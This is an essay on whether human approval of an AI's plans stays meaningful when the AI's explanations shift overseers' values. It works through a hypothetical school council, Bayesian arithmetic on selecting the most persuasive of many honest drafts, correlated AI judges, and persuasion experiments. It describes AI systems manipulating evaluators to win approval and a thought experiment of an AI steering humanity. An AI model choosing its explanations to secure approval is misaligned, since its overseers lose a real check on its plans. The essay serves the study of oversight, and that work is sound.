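# AI explanations that change what people want, and whether human control becomes circular

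## How human approval of an AI's plans can become circular

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people the authority to approve, reject or correct what an AI does. These overseers may be engineers at a company, officials in a ministry or a single user. They are valuable because they provide an independent check, a judgment that depends on how good a plan is and not on what its proposer wants. A building inspector, for example, judges wiring by its condition, regardless of what the builder hopes for.

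In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) points out that examining even one plan of a very capable AI would take a person a long time and might be impossible, because the plan would refer to the AI's own model of the world, which people cannot read. He adds that an AI doing useful work would need billions or trillions of such evaluations. The usual compromise is that the AI describes its plan in simplified form, the overseers ask questions, and the AI acts only if they approve. Their considered approval after hearing the explanation is an endorsement.

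Many people who make consequential decisions already use AI for background research. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research. These figures show that AI has a growing opportunity to influence policymakers' values, but not whether it has done so.

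### The argument

The worry about endorsement fits into five lines:

1. Overseers use approval to test the plan.
2. Whether they approve depends on what they want.
3. The explanation changes what they want.
4. The AI chooses the explanation.
5. So the AI partly sets the standard by which its overseers judge it.

This argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile or to have intentions. The AI "chooses" an explanation only in the sense that its output determines which of many possible true accounts people hear. An explanation could also change what people want in a way that counts against the plan, so the overseers' standard can change without becoming biased towards approval. That bias arises only if something favours explanations that win approval, as training can. Byrnes, following a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski, warns that an AI built to maximize the output of a human evaluation will manipulate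 or deceive the evaluator to get a high score. A milder version involves no deceit: if developers reward a system whenever people say yes, accounts that win people over will displace accounts that leave their views unchanged.

One can test the premises separately, with different methods. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much evidence approval still provides about a plan once the AI has influenced the people approving it. Only experiments can show whether explanations change what people want or only what they believe. If they do change what people want, much depends on the kind of change, since good teachers also change what their pupils care about. This is why people have long disputed where education ends and manipulation begins, and some think the line has no clean definition.

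Approval depends on what people want, but an explanation can change what they want, which leaves open whether their wants from before or after it should count. Two proposals try to avoid this circularity by judging the plan against preferences the explanation cannot change. One uses preferences the AI has not influenced, and the other uses idealized preferences, meaning what people would want with full information and long reflection. Designers can also influence the AI's choice of explanation directly, through how they train the explainer and whom else they let speak at the review.

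### A council decides about schools

In a hypothetical case, a nine-member council must decide whether to approve an AI's plan to replace most schooling with AI tutors over the next fifty years. Most members oppose the plan at first. The AI then briefs them. It makes no false statements and does not try to mislead anyone, though it has to simplify because the plan covers fifty years. After the briefing, most members approve the plan.

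When a clerk asks them why, several mention the evidence on learning. Some also say they used to think of childhood as the time when children learn to get along with classmates they did not pick. Now they think of it more as a time for children to follow their own curiosity, which the plan serves rather well.

Two explanations of the vote fit everything on the public record, and the members' approval would sound equally sincere under either one. The members may have learned something true about childhood from the briefing that they had missed. Or the briefing may have changed their values to match the plan, and would have done the same for a worse plan.

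### Beliefs and preferences

A belief is about how things are or will be, while a preference is about what a person wants or values. In the standard model of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The probabilities come from the person's beliefs and the values from their preferences.

Suppose one council member is a retired engineer who doubts that the tutors work. He values success at +10 and failure at −10, and gives success a 40% chance. His total is 4 − 6 = −2, so he votes no. The briefing includes trial results that raise his estimate to 70% without changing how he values either outcome. His total becomes 7 − 3 = +4, so he votes yes.

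A second member, a former teacher, never doubted that the tutors would teach well. She counts the gain in learning as +5 and the loss of the shared classroom as −8, for a total of −3. After the briefing she expects the same outcomes, but she now counts the loss of the classroom as only −2. Her total is now +3, so she votes yes too.

The engineer approved because of the trials, and with the same values he would have refused if they had gone badly. The teacher approved because of a preference shift, which is a change in what she values and not only in what she believes. AI researchers often represent a person's preferences by a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. In those terms, the briefing changed the engineer's forecast and the teacher's reward function. Real changes of mind are harder to classify, and a single sentence in a briefing can change both.

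### Influence without lies

Deception plants false beliefs, which an overseer may be able to catch by checking facts. Honest influence is harder to detect. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family albums to look through while dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The employer will not get through them all, so the valet can influence the will by placing a few well-chosen, genuine photographs on top.

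That case is easy to condemn, and Armstrong's remedy is for the valet to bring a representative selection or first ask the billionaire which qualities he cares about. In Armstrong's next version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or talk mostly about animals. *The limits of corrigibility* treats all of these approaches as compatible with the billionaire's half-formed values, though they would send the money to quite different places. A representative selection no longer helps much, because the billionaire has yet to work out what it should represent.

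The council example is more like the charity example than the album example, because few people come to a meeting with a fully formed view of what childhood is for.

Choosing which true things to tell people can also reinforce the views they already hold. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), which follows American voters using chatbots to work through their midterm ballots, the behavioural researcher Rafael Batista warns that a chatbot may select material that supports a user's existing leaning. The user would then leave more confident without having learned much. This is an expert's concern, not a measured result. The mechanism is the same as in the council's case, but the effect runs in the opposite direction.

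An honest explanation here means one that contains no false statement and is not meant to create a false belief, though it may simplify and leave things out. The valet with the doctored pile of albums is therefore not honest, even though he says nothing false. Armstrong stresses how easy it is to mislead with true answers. For example, an AI trying to steer the will could say, when questioned, that it was helping its employer write the will as well as he could. The council's briefing is honest by this definition, so even a perfect lie detector would not help the members judge whether their new view of childhood deserves their trust.

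### Why fifty years is harder than one

A council that approves a one-year reading programme will find out fairly soon if it made a mistake. The reading scores come in while the members still remember what they wanted and can still cancel the programme.

Programmers who work with AI are in a similar position. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's coding tool: users reject 39% of the plans that the AI presents for approval, against 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. People clearly do push back on an explained plan, at least in a setting where they can run the code and see whether it works. (Some of those rejections may be no more than requests for a revision.)

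The fifty-year plan offers no such correction, because nearly all the evidence will arrive after the members vote. By the time it arrives, the teachers will have left the profession and the buildings will have other uses. The tutors will also have raised the adults who judge the result, so if those adults are content, that is weak evidence for the same reason the council's approval was.

In the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that, relative to humans, AI might be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. An AI trying to win over a council gets feedback within minutes, as members nod or object, but it gets almost no rapid feedback on whether it is right about childhood half a century from now. If Christiano is right, an AI could become very good at persuading the council long before it became any good at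 making the plan.

### The superintelligent messiah

Besides honesty, designers can ask for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep its overseers informed and able to correct or stop it. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, describes this broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in effective control of his resources. He also wants help to "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", which raises the circularity worry, since someone who helps to clarify a preference can easily help to form it. Christiano is still optimistic. He argues that even an AI that is only roughly corrigible would help its overseers find and repair its remaining faults, so small errors should shrink over time. He calls this a basin of attraction.

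In April 2018 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety challenged that optimism with a thought experiment. It begins with a wise and charismatic human messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers, tells them openly what he intends and listens to their criticism. His followers would regard him as corrigible, but they might also drink cyanide together because he thought it was a good idea.

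In another hypothetical case, builders complete a superintelligent AI of the same character during a world crisis. It tries to act only in ways they would approve of. It defuses the crisis and cures diseases. People begin to move into a virtual world, reluctantly at first, and the AI repeatedly improves it at their request, in ways they like. A few years later, everyone in the virtual world has decided to spend eternity in blissful meditation. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher asks the AI to do something about the suffering of wild animals. The AI agrees that the meditators would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it in time. But they never did, they would now strongly disapprove of any interruption, and the AI works for their approval. It had not foreseen this outcome in any detail either.

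Critics replied that such an AI was never corrigible, because corrigibility is meant to exclude any AI that optimizes its behaviour to have some effect on its overseers, however helpful the AI believes itself to be. They argued that an AI that merely picks the actions people approve of when they see them has no reason to cultivate their future approval. The story partly supports the critics, because its AI admits to wanting people to become "progressively more actualized", which is an aim for the people themselves. The contributor withdrew the claim that the AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, but still held that a person who follows a series of suggestions, enthusiastically endorsing each one, can end up in a vast range of places, most of them bad. The underlying disagreement is about whether human reflection is robust. The contributor conceded that if it were, an AI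 that kept seeking present approval would lead to very good outcomes by default.

In his exchange under Armstrong's essay, Christiano suggested telling the cases apart by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants to get the user to value something, the user can tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI will. An AI that hides its aim has to keep lying in response to every follow-up question, which is a far more blatant failure and one that testers have a chance of exposing.

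The test works against an AI that steers people on purpose, but Wei Dai, another participant in *The limits of corrigibility* discussion, described an AI that would pass it and still mislead the user. This AI says openly that the user may be wrong about some value and sincerely offers to set out the main arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased towards certain kinds of argument, and its effort to be clear unintentionally makes those arguments very convincing. The user can question it at length, get honest answers throughout, and still come away with a mistaken value. The same could happen with the council's briefing, and the members would need some way of noticing it, whether or not the AI is called incorrigible.

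Dai also objected that if corrigibility means deferring to the user as he was at the start, nothing pulls the AI back once it has changed his mind. If it means deferring to the user as he is now, the basin of attraction becomes "a moving target", and the AI can move it. Christiano accepted the second reading and answered that the goal is for the AI to influence people's values in the way they want, so that they end up no worse off than with ordinary reflection. He also suggested that changes in how society is organized over the last few centuries, including compulsory schooling, may have shifted values more than AI will, without anyone's endorsement. That complicates any appeal to what the council wanted before the briefing, since the members formed their first view of childhood partly in the schools that the plan would replace.

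## Calculating what an endorsement still tells you

The council's vote for the tutoring plan is evidence that the plan is good, since nine people examined it and most of them thought so. The vote also gives the plan authority, because the council has the right to decide about the schools and the AI doesn't.

An endorsement can do one of these jobs without the other. A patient's consent gives the surgeon little evidence about whether an operation will work, but she may not operate without it. A film studio learns something about a film from a test audience's applause, but it doesn't need the applause to release the film.

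Influence threatens approval's role as evidence and its role as authority in different ways. It weakens the evidence when it makes people approve of bad plans nearly as often as good ones. Anyone who knows how often that happens can correct for it, much as one corrects for a scale that reads two kilos heavy. Authority can't be corrected this way. If a surgeon exploits a patient's fear of death to get her signature, the signature doesn't count as partial consent, even if the operation later turns out to have been a good idea. A council could therefore have excellent evidence for a plan and still lack a vote that authorizes it. Which kinds of influence spoil authority depends on where manipulation begins, which can't be settled by arithmetic, though arithmetic is useful for assessing the evidence.

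### Ten true explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for good plans ÷ approval rate for bad plans)

Suppose the council reviews 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, and approves 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Then 90 of the 120 approved plans are good, so the council's approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 75%.

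If the council instead gets an explanation that teaches its members something, they might approve 95% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones. Approval then raises the chance that a plan is good to about 90%. The explanation has influenced the members a great deal, and that influence makes their approval better evidence.

Approval tells you much less if the AI has ten true explanations to choose from and always presents the most persuasive. If each has an independent 30% chance of winning approval for a bad plan, the plan fails only when all ten would have failed, which has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 3%. Bad plans therefore pass about 97% of the time, and good plans almost always pass, so an approved plan has about a 51% chance of being good, hardly better than before the meeting.

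| Explanations to choose from | Bad plans that pass | Chance that a plan is good, after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

Most of the loss comes early. Two extra drafts are enough to remove more than half of what approval was worth.

Each of the ten explanations is as honest as the single one was. If the AI picked among them at random, approval would still raise the chance that the plan is good to 75%. If an opponent of the plan picked the least persuasive one, only 35% of good plans would pass, but fewer than one bad plan in 100,000 would, so approval would nearly prove that the plan is good. In all of these cases, the council hears one true explanation and is influenced by it. Approval becomes weaker evidence because the explanation is selected to win approval, not because it influences the council.

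Selection also raises the approval rate, which auditors can see in the record. The council that sees one explanation approves 60% of all plans, while the council that sees the best of ten approves more than 98%. A very low rejection rate should therefore worry anyone who audits an oversight process, although it could also mean that most of the plans are good. The 3% rejection rate for single actions in Anthropic's coding tool is consistent with both possibilities.

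### What selection achieves in practice

Assuming that the ten explanations succeed or fail independently overstates the effect of selection. If the council objects to a plan for a reason that none of the explanations addresses, all ten will fail. The AI also has to predict which explanation will work.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, AI models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. For some conversations, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the person's view. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies, or 20 in the last study, and sent the one predicted to shift it most.

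With openly available models, this selection added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. For a small model, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9. With leading commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models produce more uniform replies, which would give the selector less variety to choose from and mean that the replies were again not independent. Selection therefore had a much weaker effect in practice than in the table, though the predictor was an early one and could choose only among replies to the same instructions.

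Selection made the openly available models slightly less accurate too, by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the falsehoods did the persuading, so a fact-checker may not solve the problem. When they told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in the conversation, whether or not the claims were true, and an honest AI can also make many such claims.

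These experiments measured opinions on issues with no agreed right answer, so they can't show whether people came to approve of more bad conclusions than good ones. An experiment with factual questions can show this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports how 308 American adults answered questions with two possible answers after seeing an AI's response. The AI was right exactly half the time by design, so Bayes' rule applies directly. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Each explanation thus defended a conclusion the researchers had already chosen, rather like a briefing on behalf of a plan.

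| What the AI's response contained | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong | Chance that the AI was right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 46% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 49% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52% |
| All of these | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Comparing the rows is more informative, because it shows that explanations made people agree more often and feel more confident, but their agreement was still almost no evidence that the AI was right.

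People's agreement was somewhat more informative when they checked the sources. When they opened at least one, their agreement raised the chance that the AI was right to about 56%, compared with 50% when they had sources but opened none, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. Contradictions also helped. A few of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, such as one that claimed more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave populations that put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. An AI that selected its explanations for approval would tend to discard the contradictory ones, and overseers would lose one of the few warnings they had.

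### Can overseers allow for it?

A council that knows about the selection can discount what it hears, and economists have studied how much this helps. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate but must report the full result truthfully. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then sees incriminating results in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so she convicts them all.

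She knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Knowing this keeps her from ending up worse off on average, but it doesn't make her better off. She reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, getting twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

The AI with ten explanations has more freedom than this prosecutor, because it can withhold nine of them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) analyses that situation. A sender runs studies that the receiver can't observe and discloses whichever results she likes, provided they are real. In one example, a buyer starts out 50% sure that a product is good and will adopt it only if she becomes at least 75% sure. If the seller can run ten studies on average, a favourable study has to be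 strong enough to make the buyer about 95% sure if she took it at face value, because allowing for the studies she hasn't seen lowers that to 75%.

The council would need to become stricter in the same way. To get back to 75% when the AI picks the best of ten explanations, the members would have to fall for only about 4% of the explanations of bad plans, instead of 30%. If the AI picks from a thousand drafts, which it can produce with very little effort, they would have to fall for only roughly one in 2,500. I doubt any human committee could be that strict and still approve good plans. The council would also have to know how many drafts the AI had written.

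### Nine votes and one briefing

A large council can make up for the weakness of its members if they judge independently. If nine people do so and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. This is the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that supports much of the case for juries and committees. But if the nine always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

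People who hear the same briefing fall somewhere in between. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors observe a body of evidence, not the crime itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair will mislead all of them. A larger jury is better at interpreting the evidence, but however many jurors there are, and however able, the jury's reliability can't exceed the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

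Suppose the AI's briefing favors the right decision 75% of the time, and each council member has a 90% chance of reading it correctly. Each member is then right 70% of the time, as before. But the majority is right only 75% of the time instead of 90%, and a council of nine hundred would do no better.

AI reviewers from different companies can make many of the same mistakes, so adding more of them may help only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Individually, the models matched that majority about 68% of the time. Equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the models reached 72%.

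Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, which is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may still be correlated.

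The human figure is encouraging for councils, whose members have different life experiences, but it describes people who worked without a common adviser. Having the members do their own research at home wouldn't necessarily restore their independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which deals with forecasting, describes AI as a new form of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. If nine members each ask the same AI at home, they will look independent in the minutes even though they share an adviser.

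### Christiano's model of a distorted judgment

Paul Christiano proposed that overseers leave this discounting to an AI on their side instead of doing it themselves. In another online exchange with Wei Dai, he imagined a future in which automated systems look at most messages before a person does and warn the person about each message's intended effect. Dai asked how such a filter could tell an ordinary conversation about morality from one in which someone's AI was patiently trying to convert the reader to an ideology.

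Christiano answered with a simple model. X is the judgment a person would reach after some ideal process of deliberation. Nobody can run that process, so the person's AI observes X′, the judgment she actually reaches. The AI uses X′ to form X″, its best estimate of X, and acts on X″. An attacker who wants to change what the AI does sends the person a message to distort X′.

He claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the message can't push X″ in a direction the attacker could predict. He also claimed that if the message pushes X′ in a predictable direction, the AI will know that X′ has become less informative about X.

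For example, suppose X is equally likely to be yes or no, and a person's own judgment matches it 80% of the time. When she says yes, her AI puts the chance that X is yes at 80%. Now an attacker sends a message that changes her answer in half the cases where she would have said no, so she says yes 75% of the time instead of 50%. Her AI accounts for the message's effect, so it now puts the chance that X is yes at only 60% when she says yes, and still at 20% when she says no. Its average estimate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the same as without the message.

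In this model an attacker can't steer the AI, but he can still do harm by destroying information. An AI that followed her verdict would have been right 80% of the time before the message, but only 65% of the time after it.

This result depends heavily on the AI knowing what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows more can steer the AI's estimate even when the AI discounts the message correctly. Suppose the attacker privately knows that X is no. In such cases, the AI's estimate of the probability that X is yes would average 32% without the message, but it averages 44% with it.

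An AI that briefs a council and then interprets its vote both sends the message and reads X′. If its goal is to estimate X, it has good reason to discount approval that its own briefing produced, and a better reason to avoid briefing in ways that make the vote weaker evidence of X. An AI trained to win approval aims for X′ itself, so in this model it has neither reason.

### Whether a defender would notice

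Christiano thought that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. His clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages, predicts which will work best, and sends that one. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction about the message's likely effect.

One persuasive message proves little, since people sometimes hit on a good argument by chance. Christiano answered that the defender would notice a pattern after a few instances. As a rough illustration, suppose the defender drafts nine messages on the same subject and ranks them with the one that arrived. An ordinary message will be the most persuasive of the ten 10% of the time. A message that the attacker picked as the best of ten will come first about 53% of the time. The chance of three messages in a row coming first is one in a thousand for an honest sender and about one in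 seven for the attacker.

This test requires the defender to know what an unselected message would look like, and Christiano admitted that the defender might not. The defender sees only the message the attacker sent, not the drafts he discarded, so the defender may be unable to tell whether the message is suspiciously persuasive or whether honest thought leads to the same conclusion. Christiano expected this problem only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't. Overseers of an AI are better placed than the recipient of a stranger's letter, because they could insist on seeing the discarded drafts.

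Dai first imagined a filter that models what a person would naturally say and flags anything else. But people change their minds in unexpected ways, and he worried that when someone did, her own AI might tell her that sharing her new view would get her blocked. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters let through. If the early filters were bad, people could no longer work together to improve them, because they couldn't tell a sincere proposal from an attack. Christiano replied that he would rather judge the effects of a message than the sincerity of the speaker, though he granted that in the cases Dai cared about, his own proposal would look a lot like Dai's.

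Dai's deeper objection was that an attack could imitate a normal conversation about philosophy, or about what one ought to do, and lead to a conclusion that rests on a false philosophical claim. Neither the person nor her AI could detect the error, because nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth on such matters. Being evenly matched with the attacker is little help if neither side can recognize the error.

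I think this objection is strongest where there is no attacker. The ranking test detects selection among messages without needing a theory of philosophical truth. But an AI with a slight, sincere bias towards certain arguments, like the one Dai described years earlier, would produce ten drafts that all lean the same way, so the one it sends wouldn't stand out. A defender with similar training would probably share the bias, as Kohli's nine judges shared their mistakes, and would find nothing wrong.

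Christiano conceded that there is no definition of the ideal deliberation that is supposed to produce X, and that an AI that defers to its overseers isn't simply treating their judgment as evidence about X. He also conceded that other people's opinions are evidence about X too, which gives an advantage to attackers who know more about those people. He said he had been thinking mainly of people going about their ordinary business. He hoped humanity could put off deliberating on collective moral questions until the period of rapid technological change was over, but worried that people would go on arguing anyway. A council that has to decide what childhood should be like for the next fifty years is already deliberating on such a question.

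### When the standard itself has moved

All these calculations assume that something fixed determines whether a plan is good or bad. For Kamenica and Gentzkow, it is the judge's payoffs, which they explicitly say the prosecutor cannot affect. For Christiano, it is X.

The engineer on the council fits this framework. Both before and after the briefing, he wanted the tutors to work, so we can ask how often similar briefings lead people like him to approve of tutors that don't work.

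The former teacher doesn't fit this calculation, because the briefing changed how much the loss of the shared classroom mattered to her. The plan is bad by her earlier values, which makes her approval one of the council's errors, but it is good by her later values, which makes her original opposition the error. Bayes' rule requires an approval rate for bad plans, and nobody can supply one for her without first deciding whether her earlier or later values define "bad".

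Judging a plan by the values she holds after the briefing removes the problem too easily. If she also votes by those values, she will approve every good plan and no bad ones. Her approval is then perfect evidence that a plan is good, no matter how the AI chose its explanation or what it was trying to get her to accept.

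## Testing whether an AI changed what people value

Whether the briefing changed the former teacher's values is a factual question that an experiment can help to answer, regardless of which values should count. Researchers have often measured how AI changes people's opinions but seldom how it changes their values, and in most of their experiments someone had told the AI to persuade.

### What a test needs

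Testers need to record people's views before they hear from the AI, because people who have changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. But ratings can also change without the AI's influence. Someone who gives an extreme rating today will tend to give a milder one next week, because chance helped to make the first one extreme. This is called regression to the mean, and it can be mistaken for persuasion.

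Testers can use a control conversation to measure how much people's answers would have changed anyway. Some participants talk to a similar chatbot for about as long about an unrelated topic, and the testers subtract the change in this group from the change in the main group. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had some Americans who believed a conspiracy theory chat with an AI about topics such as cats and dogs. Their belief fell by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 14.6 points among believers whose AI argued against the theory, so regression to the mean explains very little of that effect.

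The test should also have a later phase without the AI. A rating given seconds after a conversation may reflect politeness, or whichever argument the person heard last. A shift that lasts for weeks, or that shows up in decisions the person makes without the AI, is more likely to be a real change in what they value.

Separating values from beliefs is harder. One way is to ask people for a forecast, such as how much the tutors will improve learning, and then ask them to rate an outcome the testers describe: "Suppose children learn this much more and no longer share a classroom. How good or bad is that?" After the briefing, the engineer would change only his forecast, and the teacher would change only her rating.

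Even this method can fail, because people fill in details the question leaves out. If the briefing leads the teacher to expect that children will make friends elsewhere, she will mind losing the classroom less, even though she values friendship as much as before.

### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

An experiment at the University of Hong Kong comes closest to testing values directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people with an average age of 23 to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

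After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. In the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about everyday topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The persuading chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach. They also told it to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, without revealing which way it was pushing. (For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.) Only 26 of the participants who returned had experienced both directions. These are their average ratings:

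| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the chatbot's arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the steering, though someone could notice it and still like the chatbot.

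The flat control row can hide regression to the mean, because it averages high first ratings, which tend to drift down, with low ones, which tend to drift up. Teng and colleagues therefore checked the high and low control ratings separately. Neither changed significantly during the five-minute conversations, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers read this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, and that some of the two-week change would probably have happened without the chatbot.

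A second problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Thinking about an act for five minutes might by itself make anyone's judgment more moderate, and the control conversations can't rule this out because they weren't about the acts. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed in each conversation would have been a better test.

The abstract gives the largest effect after two weeks as 2.069 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), while the results section gives 2.269. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the conversation and at follow-up didn't differ significantly.

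It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. The chatbot's instructions suggested making people more lenient by bringing up the pressure someone was under, what they might not have known, and whether the harm could be undone. A participant might have imagined a manager in a more difficult situation and judged that manager by the same values as before. The participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently than their moral ratings, which also suggests that the change was narrower than the paper's title implies. The researchers reply that punishment is a separate judgment that the chatbot wasn't meant to change.

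### Decisions made after the AI has gone

Choices can reveal preferences that people wouldn't report. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people play a hiring manager and make 60 decisions, each between two candidates. Participants made the first 20 alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendation, and the last 20 alone. When a man competed with a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

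People followed the recommendation about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only eight of the 294 noticed any systematic bias. Half of the groups also saw a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result. For example, it might state that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

In the final phase, people who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender that the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people resist the AI's preference, perhaps without realizing it, and overcorrect.

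This result rests on much less data than you would expect from the headline number. The researchers counted only pairs with equal total scores, so that differences in qualifications wouldn't confound the result. Just 130 participants had seen such pairs both before and after the AI's advice, which left 31 to 37 people in each of the four groups. There was also no group with an unbiased AI, so the experiment provides clearer evidence that the groups diverged than of how far each one moved.

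The explanations were also false. In every pair of a man and a woman, the AI chose based only on gender, so a better education score would have changed nothing. We therefore can't infer from this experiment what honest explanations would do. It does show that an explanation can change later decisions in a direction nobody intended. A council would miss that change if it only measured how often members agreed with the AI.

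### Convinced by reasons, or deferring?

People may accept an AI's advice because its reasons convince them or because they simply take its word. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to tell these apart using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. British participants marked their view on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the generous option.

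In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of either selfish or generous advice. The selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than the generous advice did. Whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a human philosopher made no significant difference, although people rated the human as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first tried the AI adviser on other problems. It gave half of these people absurd answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. That half trusted the adviser much less, but the researchers found no sign that its later advice on the dilemma influenced them less.

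The third study tested the effect of the reasons, with 663 people who all received selfish advice. One group got good reasons. Another got only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third got absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sell for too little. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and defer to it if it seems good enough.

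The advice was short and the stakes were low, and council members would presumably think harder about fifty years of schooling. Also, no group read the restated dilemma without a recommendation, so some of the change may have come from thinking about it a second time. But a council could still use the method. If a recommendation alone raises approval as much as a full explanation does, the members' approval doesn't show that they understood the plan.

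Factual beliefs seem to depend more on reasons. In the first of the two *Just the Facts* experiments, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI, and Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard attempt to persuade | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
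| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning did clearly worse. It still told people that the theory was false, so it should have worked about as well as the others if people had merely been deferring to the AI. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so the other versions may still differ in effectiveness.

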